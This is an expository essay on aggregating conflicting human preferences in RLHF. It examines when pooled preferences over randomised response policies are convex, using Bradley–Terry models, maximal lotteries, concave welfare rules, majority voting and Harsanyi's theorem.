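# Combining Conflicting Human Preferences over AI Responses: Convexity and Randomised Policies

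## Candidate responses, mixed policies and what convexity means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that people like its outputs better. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, then train the model further to favour outputs with high scores. When people disagree, the developer has to turn conflicting judgements into one way of behaving. One option is to let the model randomise, giving one kind of answer some of the time and another kind the rest. Economists have long used a condition on preferences, called convexity, under which mixtures tend to look attractive. It is far from obvious that a population's preferences over a model's behaviour meet this condition, and whether they do depends heavily on what is being mixed.

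### From comparisons to a policy

An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses, each a complete output the model could give, and picks the better one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Many annotators are paid raters working in a purpose-built interface, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, also describes applications that show users two responses during everyday use and record which one they pick. Some projects collect rankings of several responses, which developers often split into pairs before training.

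Pairwise comparisons are popular because a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, but still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. The resulting label records which response the rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of some 2,582 sets of prompt and responses. Their disagreements are visible only because of this overlap. Preference labels are judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural setting and sometimes in a hurry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that two reasonable annotators may disagree.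 Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular reply saying that healing takes time.

The next step fits a reward model, a function that gives each response one score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers response y to response z depend only on the difference between their scores r(y) and r(z), through the logistic function:

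P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The developer fits the model by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and the other 40 prefer B. With only these two responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The fit would be identical if all 100 annotators shared the same uncertain opinion and each favoured A with probability 0.6. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, criticises the standard reading of such scores because it treats annotators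 as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. If the conflicts are real, fitting the scores already pools the annotators' preferences. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would.

Scores do not yet determine what the model does. For that one needs a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses for each prompt. A language model is a policy in this sense, since it samples its output. Developers train the policy to earn a high average score, minus a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving away from a reference model (typically the same model before this stage of training). If training could set every probability freely, the best policy for this objective would be

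π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the reference model and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Take the gap of 0.41 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability. With β = 1 the trained policy gives A 60% of the time, with β = 5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β = 10 the figure is 98%. So the output can match the 60–40 split among annotators, but only at one particular setting of β. Nothing in the objective aims at that match.

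### Lotteries and blends

For a single prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses. A pure policy always gives the same response, and a mixed policy gives positive probability to more than one.

A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Responses are strings of text, and nobody has defined a weighted average of two strings, so there is no line between responses A and B and no response that lies 30% of the way along it. Having a practically unlimited number of possible responses does not change this, since each is still a separate point. More generally, Richter and Rubinstein (2019) point out in *Convex preferences* that the standard definition of a convex preference relies on algebraic structure that some spaces of alternatives lack.

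Their own remedy keeps the set of alternatives unchanged and defines convexity using criteria. Suppose a department judges job candidates on research, teaching and charm. To persuade a colleague that b is at least as good as a, it should be enough to find, for each criterion, a candidate who is no better than b on that criterion and whom the colleague ranks at least as high as a. A preference is convex relative to the chosen criteria if this kind of argument always holds for it. One could apply the idea to AI responses, using criteria such as accuracy, warmth and caution. But it constrains only how someone ranks the responses themselves, so it has no bearing on whether to randomise among them.

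The more common remedy changes the objects of preference from responses to lotteries. With three responses, a lottery is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with equal weights gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which is also a lottery. Any weighted average of two lotteries is a lottery, so the lotteries form a convex set. For two responses this set is a line segment from "always A" to "always B", and for three it is a triangle with the pure policies at its corners. Following the average of two policies means tossing a coin to decide which policy to use and then sampling a response from it.

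A lottery over two responses is different from a blend of them. In the bereavement example, a 50–50 lottery sends half of the users the religious reply and half the secular one, each in full. A blend is a single response that combines the two, such as a message that mentions both faith and the time healing takes. In the triangle picture, a blend is a new corner, outside the set of lotteries over the original replies. We can't infer where people would rank the blend from how they rank the original replies. Someone might prefer it to both, or find it evasive and rank it last.

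Survey data can also blur the difference. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people sets of responses that included one from each pole of a value dimension (secular against traditional, for instance) and a balanced one. They coded the poles as 1 and 0 and the balanced response as 0.5, then averaged each person's choices over many prompts. The averages have a single peak near 0.5, though many people are well away from it. But a person can score 0.5 either by always choosing the balanced response or by choosing each pole equally often. Only the first pattern is evidence that the person prefers blends, and neither shows whether they would welcome a random draw.

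In other settings, the average of two options is itself a compromise. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) illustrates its theory with 100 delegates who must divide a tax budget between education, transportation, health and the military. Proposal A allots 40, 30, 20 and 10% to the four departments, and proposal B allots 30, 10, 40 and 20%. The half-and-half mixture allots 35, 20, 30 and 15%, which is another budget the country could adopt. Mixing two AI responses in the same way gives only an equal chance of receiving each. Economists commonly justify convexity by saying that people prefer a bit of everything to a lot of one thing. That reason fits budgets and shopping baskets, but assuming convexity for lotteries over responses would need a different justification.

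### One-sided and two-sided convexity

For any policy p, the other policies fall into three sets: those better than p, those worse than p and those equally good. Definitions of convexity restrict the shapes of these sets.

Economists mostly use a one-sided definition of convexity. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, call a preference convex if, whenever x is at least as good as y, every mixture of x and y is also at least as good as y. One of the equivalent definitions they list is that, for any policy p, the policies strictly better than p form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also strictly better than p.

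Brandl and Brandt use a two-sided definition of convexity. For any policy p, the policies better than p must form a convex set, and so must the policies worse than p. Each set must also remain convex when the policies equally good as p are added to it. Mixing two policies that are worse than p therefore never produces one that matches or beats p.

A few imaginary people bring out the difference. Let each of them judge policies that give A with probability q and B otherwise.

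Someone who ranks policies by expected utility assigns a number to each of A and B and values a mixed policy at the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. This value changes linearly with q, so the preference is convex under both definitions.

Suppose a cautious person is torn between two ways of valuing the responses. In one, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and in the other these values are reversed. The person scores each policy by the less favourable valuation, so a policy is worth q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. (Quah and Tang mention caution of this sort as a source of convex preferences over risky prospects.) The best policy is the 50–50 lottery, and the policies better than any given one form an interval around it, so the one-sided definition holds. The two-sided definition fails because "always A" and "always B" are both worse than the 50–50 lottery, but their even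 mixture is that lottery.

A third person dislikes unpredictability and scores a policy by q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. Both pure policies score 1, but mixing them evenly gives the 50–50 lottery, which scores 1/2. This preference therefore fails even the one-sided definition of convexity.

Convexity gives only limited support for mixing. It ensures that a mixture is no worse than the worse of its two ingredients, but not that it is better than both. For example, an expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B has a convex preference and wants A every time. Quah and Tang also define strict convexity, under which a person who finds two policies equally good must strictly prefer any genuine mixture of them. The two-sided definition rules this out because it requires equally good policies to form a convex set, so a person who is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent among all the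 lotteries over them.

The two-sided definition leaves room for cyclic preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Quah and Tang rule these out by assuming transitivity, meaning that whoever ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z also ranks x at least as high as z. Brandl and Brandt drop that assumption. They rely on a 1971 theorem by Hugo Sonnenschein, which guarantees a best option in every closed, bounded and convex set of lotteries if the preference is convex and continuous (small changes in a lottery do not overturn a strict preference). Sonnenschein needed convexity only on the better side.

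"Convex" also describes training losses, including the logistic loss used to fit a Bradley–Terry model. There it refers to the shape of the loss function, which implies nothing about whether anyone prefers mixed policies.

### Majorities and two example populations

A pooled preference is a single preference that the developer constructs from those of many people, and the oldest way to construct one is by majority. The majority margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a majority comparison. There may be no such winner, because majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Halpern and colleagues point out that this can happen even when every annotator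 is consistent, because a different set of people makes up the majority each time.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also shows that if the majority preferences contain no cycle, some reward model can represent them.

In the first of two invented populations, the two-group split, 60% of people prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B to A. The responses could be the religious and secular replies to the grieving user. A is the Condorcet winner by 20 percentage points, but choosing it gives 40% of people the response they like less.

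The three-group profile has three responses. For each person, a first place is worth 1, a second place 0.5 and a third place 0.

| Share of people | Ranking, best first | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 35% | b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | c, a, b | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The 40% group and the 25% group both rank a above b, so a beats b by 65 to 35. The 40% and 35% groups rank b above c, so b beats c by 75 to 25. The 35% and 25% groups rank c above a, so c beats a by 60 to 40. The majorities form a cycle, and whichever response a pure policy gives, at least 60% of people prefer the same alternative.

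A mixed policy could give B some of the time in the two-group split, and could divide its output among a, b and c in the three-group profile. The question is whether the pooled preference over policies in such populations is convex and, if it is, whether that justifies randomising as an answer to the disagreement.

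## When a pooled preference over policies is convex

The same people with the same opinions can have a convex pooled preference over policies under one pooling rule and a badly non-convex one under another. This section covers four rules: adding up people's expected utilities, averaging the chance that one policy's response is preferred to another's, applying a concave function to expected utilities, and holding a majority vote between whole policies.

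Apart from averaging win probabilities, these rules need an assumption about how people value lotteries. Suppose for now that everyone ranks policies by expected utility, and write u_i(y) for person i's utility from response y:

U_i(p) = Σ_y p(y) · u_i(y)

Real people may not behave this way. If they do, each person's preference is convex in the two-sided sense, so any failure of convexity in the pooled preference must come from the pooling.

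### The set of achievable utilities

A policy's utility vector lists the expected utility it gives each person. In the two-group split, suppose everyone values the response they prefer at 1 and the other at 0. "Always A" then gives each member of the 60% group 1 and each member of the 40% group 0, which can be written as (1, 0), with one entry per group. "Always B" gives (0, 1), and a policy that chooses A with probability q gives (q, 1 − q). These vectors form the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

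Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two policies mixes their utility vectors in the same proportions. The achievable vectors are therefore the weighted averages of the pure policies' vectors. With finitely many responses, they form a convex polytope (a segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional counterpart), and each corner is the utility vector of a pure policy.

A blend of the two replies would add a new point. If both groups value the blend at 0.7, its vector (0.7, 0.7) lies beyond the segment. Both groups then prefer the blend to the 50–50 lottery, which gives them 0.5 each. If both value the blend at 0.3, both prefer the lottery.

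The same geometry applies to interactions that last many steps. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes a policy by the expected frequency of each combination of state and action. The possible frequencies form a polytope too, and each person's expected return is linear in them. Averaging the frequencies of two policies is again equivalent to choosing between the policies with a single coin toss at the start.

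### Adding expected utilities

Give person i a weight w_i and score each policy by the weighted sum of expected utilities. Swapping the order of summation gives

W(p) = Σ_i w_i · U_i(p) = Σ_y p(y) · S(y), where S(y) = Σ_i w_i · u_i(y)

The pooled score of a policy is the average of the response totals S(y), weighted by their probabilities. The policies that score above a given p lie on one side of a flat boundary and those that score below it lie on the other, so both sets are convex. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some pure policy is always optimal. A mixed policy can at best match it, and does so only if every response it uses has the highest total.

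With equal weights, the two-group split gives W = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, so the best policy is to always choose A. If the 40% group has more at stake and values B at 1.5, the sum is 0.6 whatever q is, and every policy is optimal. At 1.4 the best policy is again to always choose A, and at 1.6 it is to always choose B. A 60–40 lottery is therefore optimal only when the ratio of stakes is exactly 1.5, and then every other lottery is optimal too.

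Geometrically, maximising a weighted sum means going as far across the polytope as possible in the direction set by the weights. The maximum is at a corner, unless that direction is exactly perpendicular to one of the sides, in which case every point on that side is optimal. The best policy can still be a compromise. If both groups value the blend at 0.7, its total of 0.7 exceeds A's 0.6, so it is best to give the blend every time.

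*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a model that faces many two-option queries. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of some fixed features of the options. The achievable effects on people's welfare then form a convex polytope. Unless the averaged preference is exactly indifferent on some query, the weighted sum has a unique optimum at a corner, where the model makes a deterministic choice on every query. A real model, whose choice probabilities follow a logistic function, only approaches this point as its parameters grow in magnitude. The paper bounds the relative welfare loss at scale ν by 2·exp(−νm), where m is the smallest nonzero gap in averaged utility on any query. With m = 0.1, a scale of 50 guarantees a loss below about 1.4%, but with m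 = 0.01 the same guarantee requires a scale of 500. A model can therefore keep randomising for a long time on queries where the averaged utilities are close, even though randomising does not improve the objective.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the classic argument for adding utilities in this way. Alamdari and colleagues object that the answer depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. Doubling one person's rewards leaves their favourite policy unchanged but may change the group's. In the two-group split, scaling up the minority's utilities is enough to move the optimum from always A to always B.

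This objection doesn't affect convexity, because the pooled score is linear whatever the scales are. Even if the reward model were wrong about everyone's utilities, the pooled preference would still be convex, since a policy's average reward is also linear in its probabilities. The KL penalty does make the full training objective strictly concave and its optimum typically mixed, but that curvature comes from the penalty alone and would be there even if everyone agreed.

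### Averaging win probabilities

Another approach starts from comparisons between single responses and needs no utilities. Write m(y, z) for the majority margin of y over z. Draw one response from policy p and, independently, one from policy q. The expected margin is

M(p, q) = Σ_y Σ_z p(y) · q(z) · m(y, z)

and p beats q if this number is positive. In Brandl and Brandt's interpretation, one also draws a person at random, and p beats q if that person is more likely to prefer p's response than q's.

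For a fixed opponent q, M(p, q) is a weighted average of the individual responses' margins against q, so it is linear in p. The policies that beat q therefore form a half-space within the set of lotteries, as do the policies that lose to q. Both sets are therefore convex, which makes the preference convex in the two-sided sense.

The pooled preference need not be transitive. In the three-group profile, a beats b by 30 percentage points, b beats c by 50, and c beats a by 20. Cycles can appear even with one person whose ranking of responses is consistent. Suppose someone ranks four responses w, x, y, z from best to worst and, between two policies, prefers the one more likely to give the better response.

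- Always giving x beats a policy that gives w 40% of the time and y 60% of the time, by 60 to 40.
- That policy beats one that gives w 60% of the time and z 40% of the time, by 40 to 36, with ties in the remaining draws.
- The policy with w and z beats always giving x, by 60 to 40.

Brandl and Brandt call this effect the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. With only a finite list of options, a cycle like this could leave no best choice. Because this preference is convex and continuous, Sonnenschein's 1971 theorem guarantees that there is a best choice among lotteries.

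The proof is short, and Border gives a version in *Fixed point theory* that goes roughly as follows. For each policy x, let F(x) be the set of policies that x does not beat. Continuity makes these sets closed, and a best policy is one that lies in all of them. Now take any mixture y of policies x₁, …, xₙ. If all of x₁, …, xₙ beat y, then by convexity every mixture of them would beat y. But y is such a mixture, and it can't beat itself, so y lies in at least one of the sets F(x₁), …, F(xₙ). By the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a result from topology, closed sets that cover mixtures in this way have a point in common. The proof doesn't use transitivity, and instead of full convexity Border needs only the weaker condition that no policy is a mixture of policies that beat it.

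In the three-group profile, the best policy gives a 50% of the time, b 20% and c 30%. Against a, it loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 points from giving b and gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 from giving c, for a total of zero. Against b it gains 15 and loses 15, and against c it gains 10 and loses 10. By linearity, it also ties with every other policy. A lottery that no other lottery beats in expected margin is called a maximal lottery.

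Mixing helps here only in that the lottery loses to no other policy, whereas every pure policy loses to at least one. The lottery does not beat the responses it contains, and two-sided convexity means that no lottery can. Mixing does not help in the two-group split, where A beats every other policy. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves the general pattern for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a training method in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. Leaving ties aside, the NLHF solution is mixed if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A mixed solution always uses at least three responses, so two opposed groups choosing between two responses never produce a mixed solution.

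This pattern also depends on averaging the raw probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games that apply a function Ψ to each pairwise probability before averaging. The payoff is still linear in each policy, but only some choices of Ψ guarantee a mixed solution when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Applying a concave function to expected utilities

Someone who cares about how utility is distributed may want to score policies by a function that rewards balance. Let W be a strictly concave function of the utility vector, such as the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities. If two policies p and q have different utility vectors, the vector of their even mixture is the midpoint between them, and strict concavity gives

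W(midpoint) > ½W(p) + ½W(q) ≥ the smaller of W(p) and W(q)

The same holds for uneven mixtures. If p and q both beat some policy r, any mixture of them does too, so the better sets are convex. The inequality also shows that if p and q score the same, their mixture scores more than either.

With square roots, the two-group split gives W = 0.6√q + 0.4√(1 − q). "Always A" scores 0.6 and "always B" scores 0.4. The best policy gives A about 69% of the time and scores 0.72. The two-sided definition therefore fails, as it did for the cautious person torn between two valuations.

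The right amount of mixing depends heavily on the function. Replacing square roots with logarithms, which maximises what economists call Nash welfare, means giving A 60% of the time. Maximising the lowest expected utility, a function that is concave but not strictly so, means giving it 50% of the time. Even a strictly concave function doesn't always favour a lottery. If both groups value the blend at 0.7, giving it every time scores 0.84 under the square-root rule, and no lottery does better.

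Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, derive a rule of this kind from a concern for fair chances. They start from an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. A government that adds up expected utilities is indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen and tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. Epstein and Segal turn this into an axiom. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but someone strictly prefers the first and someone else strictly prefers the second, then society must strictly prefer an even mixture to either lottery. A further axiom requires that when society is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between mixing them in any given proportions and mixing them in the reverse proportions,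 such as one-third to two-thirds and two-thirds to one-third.

These axioms, continuity and respect for unanimous preferences all hold exactly when welfare is a quadratic, strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave function of expected utilities. Strict quasi-concavity is weaker than strict concavity but still makes the better sets convex. For two people, one such function is U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂, which equals 1 when either citizen is given the good and 1.25 for the coin toss.

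These results require applying the welfare function ex ante, to people's expected utilities before the draw. If it is applied ex post, to the utilities people end up with, each response y has a fixed welfare level W(y), and a policy's score is Σ_y p(y) · W(y). This score is again linear in the probabilities, so some pure policy is always optimal. In the two-group split, always choosing A is optimal under the ex post square-root rule, because every draw leaves one group with a utility of 1 and the other with 0.

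Both versions have problems. *Assessing risky social situations* criticises ex post concave welfare for overriding people's own preferences even when there is no inequality. Suppose everyone receives either a sure 0.5 or an even chance of 1 or 0.1, with the same draw applying to all. Everyone prefers the gamble because its expected utility is 0.55, but the average square root of utility is 0.66 for the gamble and 0.71 for the sure thing. The same work also records the objection that the ex ante version is inconsistent over time. Once the coin has landed, one citizen has no chance left, and the reasoning that favoured the first toss seems to favour another.

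### Majority votes between policies

If people vote on whole policies, each voting for the one with the higher expected utility, then each person's preference is convex but the majority preference is not. To see this with three voters, we can fix a policy r and record how much each voter gains or loses when another policy replaces it.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result against r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
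| Policy 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | wins 2–1 |
| Policy 2 | −3 | +1 | +1 | wins 2–1 |
| Even mixture | −1 | +1 | −1 | loses 1–2 |

The policies that voters 1 and 2 both prefer to r form a convex set, and so do the policies that voters 2 and 3 both prefer. A policy wins if any such pair prefers it, so the winning policies form a union of convex sets, and a line from one set to another can pass outside the union. Reversing every sign in the table gives two policies that lose to r but whose mixture wins, so the worse sets aren't convex either.

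If r and the two policies in the table are pure, averaging win probabilities reverses the result for the same mixture. Whichever response the mixture produces, two of the three voters prefer it to r's, so the mixture beats r by a margin of one third. The large losses do affect a vote between policies, because voters 1 and 3 each weigh a possible loss of 3 against a possible gain of 1. In RLHF, annotators compare single responses and are not asked to vote on policies, so their comparisons provide data for averaging win probabilities.

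Without convexity, Sonnenschein's theorem doesn't apply, and there may be no best policy. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, illustrates the problem with a club that must choose one entertainment for its 101 members. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans both find the musical only slightly better than the option they like least. In a vote between sure options, the musical beats each of the others 51–50. But a 50–50 lottery between football and ballet beats the musical 100–1.

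The lottery can also be beaten. Suppose the member who loves musicals prefers football to ballet. Then 51 members prefer football to ballet, so they also prefer football for certain to a lottery between the two. Football therefore beats the lottery, which beats the musical, which beats football.

Zeckhauser shows that, ties aside, every mixed policy loses a majority vote to some other policy. If a lottery gives positive probability to two responses and a majority prefers one of them to the other, the same majority prefers the policy that moves all the less popular response's probability to the more popular one. In the three-group profile, no policy beats the lottery of 50% a, 20% b and 30% c in expected margin, but it loses a vote against 70% a and 30% c by 65 to 35. The pure policies also lose because of the cycle, so no policy is unbeaten.

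A response that is the first choice of a majority does survive, which is why "always A" wins every vote in the two-group split. A middle option, such as a blend of two opposed replies, can also survive if people dislike it little enough. Zeckhauser works this out for three voters, who favour the left, middle and right options respectively. The left and right voters each value their favourite at 100 and the opposite extreme at 0. If they value the middle option at 70 and 60, the left voter wants at least a 70% chance of the left option before giving up the middle, and the right voter wants at least a 60% chance of the right one, so no lottery can satisfy both. If the values are 40 and 20, any lottery with between a 40% and an 80% chance of the left option defeats the middle. In general, with three such voters, the middle option survives when the two values add up to more than 100.

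A later paper, *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions*, gives more examples of such cycles. It also considers maximising the product of people's utilities, partly to give minorities more influence. That would replace the vote with a concave welfare function.

### The four rules compared

The entries below do not cover exact ties. In the last column, everyone in the two-group split values their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0.

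| Pooling rule | Better sets convex? | Worse sets convex? | Can mixing be strictly better? | Best policy in the two-group split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | Yes | Yes | No | Always A |
| Averaged win probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, in that a lottery can be unbeaten when every pure policy loses to something | Always A |
| Strictly concave function of expected utilities | Yes | Not in general | Yes, a lottery can score higher than every pure policy | A about 69% of the time with square roots |
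| Majority vote between policies | Not in general | Not in general | Only against particular rivals, since every lottery loses to some other policy | Always A |

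## The case for one averaged reward and one best response

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to work out how much each response is worth to each person, take the average, and always give the response with the highest average. On this view, the average already includes the minority's interests, weighted by how many people share them and how much is at stake, and sometimes giving a worse response would not raise the average.

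In the two-group split with equal stakes, this means always giving A, unless a blend has a higher average. Randomising is optimal only among responses that tie for the highest average. The view allows for differences between users. If a grieving user's prompt mentions their church, the relevant average is over the people who would write such a prompt, so the best response may change. The view assumes that adding up utilities is the right way to pool preferences.

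### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out, the theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which imply that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
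- The preferences of a "social observer", whoever judges on society's behalf, satisfy the same axioms.
- The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by

W(p) = Σ_i w_i · U_i(p) + b

with a positive weight w_i for each person and a constant b.

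The premises imply a weighted sum even though none of them is about adding utilities. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utility, the observer must be indifferent between them, so W depends only on the utility vector. Mixing two lotteries averages their utility vectors, and it also averages their W values in the same proportions because the observer maximises expected utility too. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. Anyone who wants to pool preferences differently therefore has to reject a premise. For example, a developer who scores policies by a strictly concave function of people's expected utilities rejects the second.

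The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer who has the same chance of being each member of society and must choose without knowing which one they will be. If this observer maximises expected utility, they will rank policies by the plain average of the members' utilities. Mongin and Pivato point out that the observer must set aside even their own preferences, which comes close to giving up their identity, so it is unclear whose judgement the ranking represents.

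The economist Amartya Sen raised a different worry, that the utilities the theorem adds up may not measure welfare. Suppose someone prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. This reflects their attitude to a gamble, but it doesn't establish that the first $500 would do them more good than the second, which a utilitarian needs to know. Mongin and Pivato accept the logical point but think critics often overstate it. The utilities could still measure welfare, and several sets of additional axioms would give them that meaning.

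Unanimity can also mislead when people hold different factual beliefs. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 40%. An option pays the first person 20 if the event happens and costs them 10 if it doesn't, and does the reverse for the second. Each expects to gain 8, so both prefer the option to getting nothing, but only because they disagree about the facts. When beliefs differ, Harsanyi's premises can contradict one another. The lottery over a model's responses doesn't cause this problem, because the sampling probabilities are the same for everyone, but the problem might arise if annotators disagree about the responses' consequences, as when they compare two pieces of financial advice.

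### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the premise that the social observer maximises expected utility. He objected to the indifference described earlier between tossing a coin for an indivisible good and giving it to the first of two identical citizens. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives the second citizen a "fair shake".

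The averaging view already allows a developer to break ties by randomising, but Diamond's point seems to apply to near-ties too. If flipping a coin is strictly better when the citizens' utilities are equal, it should remain better when the first citizen would enjoy the good very slightly more, unless society's judgement changes abruptly. Suppose a population is divided evenly between A and B, where A's supporters value A at 1.01 and B's supporters value B at 1. Maximising the sum means choosing A every time, but someone who accepts Diamond's point would probably still randomise.

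Harsanyi replied that a social observer should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this begs the question, since examples like Diamond's are a way of testing what those standards are. The economist Mark Machina offered a similar case, in which a mother could give a treat to either of her two children but prefers to draw lots. Her preference violates expected utility theory, but Machina thought it rationally defensible.

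Harsanyi's deeper reply was that Diamond's example leaves out an earlier lottery. Before anyone knew which citizen they would be, each had the same chance of becoming the lucky one, in what Harsanyi called the "great lottery of life". Once we count that lottery, he argued, we have no reason to prefer a second one. His argument depends on treating the chance of being a certain person just like the chance of getting a certain outcome. Simon Grant and his coauthors have since argued that the two kinds of chance may call for different axioms. It also seems unlikely to console the 40% in the two-group split that they might have been born with the majority's tastes.

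Some defenders of the sum instead redescribe the outcomes. They argue that losing a fair toss is a different experience from losing without having had a chance, so a full description of what happens to people should include the procedure. Harsanyi's theorem can still hold if people's utilities include their concern for fairness. But these defenders must then give up the conclusion that a single AI response is best. If a person's utility from receiving A depends on how likely they were to receive B, a policy's value is no longer the probability-weighted average of fixed response values, and a mixed policy can be strictly better than any single response.

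Dropping expected utility for society isn't enough to justify Diamond's preference for the coin toss. Mongin and Pivato consider an observer who accepts only a much weaker principle, that options with equally good results in every state of the world are equally good. However the coin lands, one citizen gets the good and the other doesn't. If the observer doesn't care which citizen gets it, the coin toss is again no better than giving it to one of them for certain. To prefer the coin toss, the observer has to value people's chances themselves, apart from what they eventually receive. The case for one best response is therefore strongest for people who judge policies ex post, by what users actually get.

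### One reward for several types of user

Harsanyi's theorem takes utilities as given. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by asking what choice data can determine. They divide people into user types, each with its own reward function r_u. The chance that someone of type u prefers y to z depends on the difference r_u(y) − r_u(z), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The developer needs a function f that turns the types' rewards for a response into one reward. Shirali and colleagues want the resulting training problem to have the same optimal policy for every set of rewards that fits the data, since otherwise the optimal policy would depend on something nobody could observe.

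Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, so that type's choices stay the same. The constant may vary from type to type. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions such as continuity, f can be immune to all such shifts only if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes maximising the reward of the worst-off type. Suppose response A gives two types rewards of 1 and 0, and response B gives them 0 and 1. If we add 5 to the first type's rewards, A gives 6 and 0 and B gives 5 and 1, so B is better for the worse-off type. If we add 5 to the second type's rewards instead, A is better. We could not learn which version is right from any amount of choice data. Averaging avoids this problem because adding a constant to one type's rewards changes the average for every response by the same amount.

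The result is limited in two ways. The formal statement requires only that f always order the responses in the same way, and the exponential of an average would also meet that condition. Only the stronger requirement that the optimal policy under a KL penalty stay the same excludes it. More importantly, f may depend only on the rewards of the response it is scoring. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda scores fall outside the result because they compare each response with others. A rule that maximised the smallest gain over the reference model's average reward would also fall outside it, because the unknown constants cancel. So the proposition counts against applying egalitarian rules to raw rewards, but not against egalitarian rules in general.

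In this argument, the scale of each type's rewards also comes from how consistently its members choose. Doubling a type's rewards would push its choice probabilities towards 0 and 1, which would be visible in the data. But people can choose consistently between responses even when little is at stake for them. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weight for each person the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

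Even a developer who accepts all this can't compute the average from anonymous labels. Multiplying everyone's rewards by 1,000 and then adding enough indifferent people to make the original population one in a thousand leaves the average reward unchanged, but turns almost all the labels into coin flips. Shirali and colleagues use this construction to prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward without information about who gave which label.

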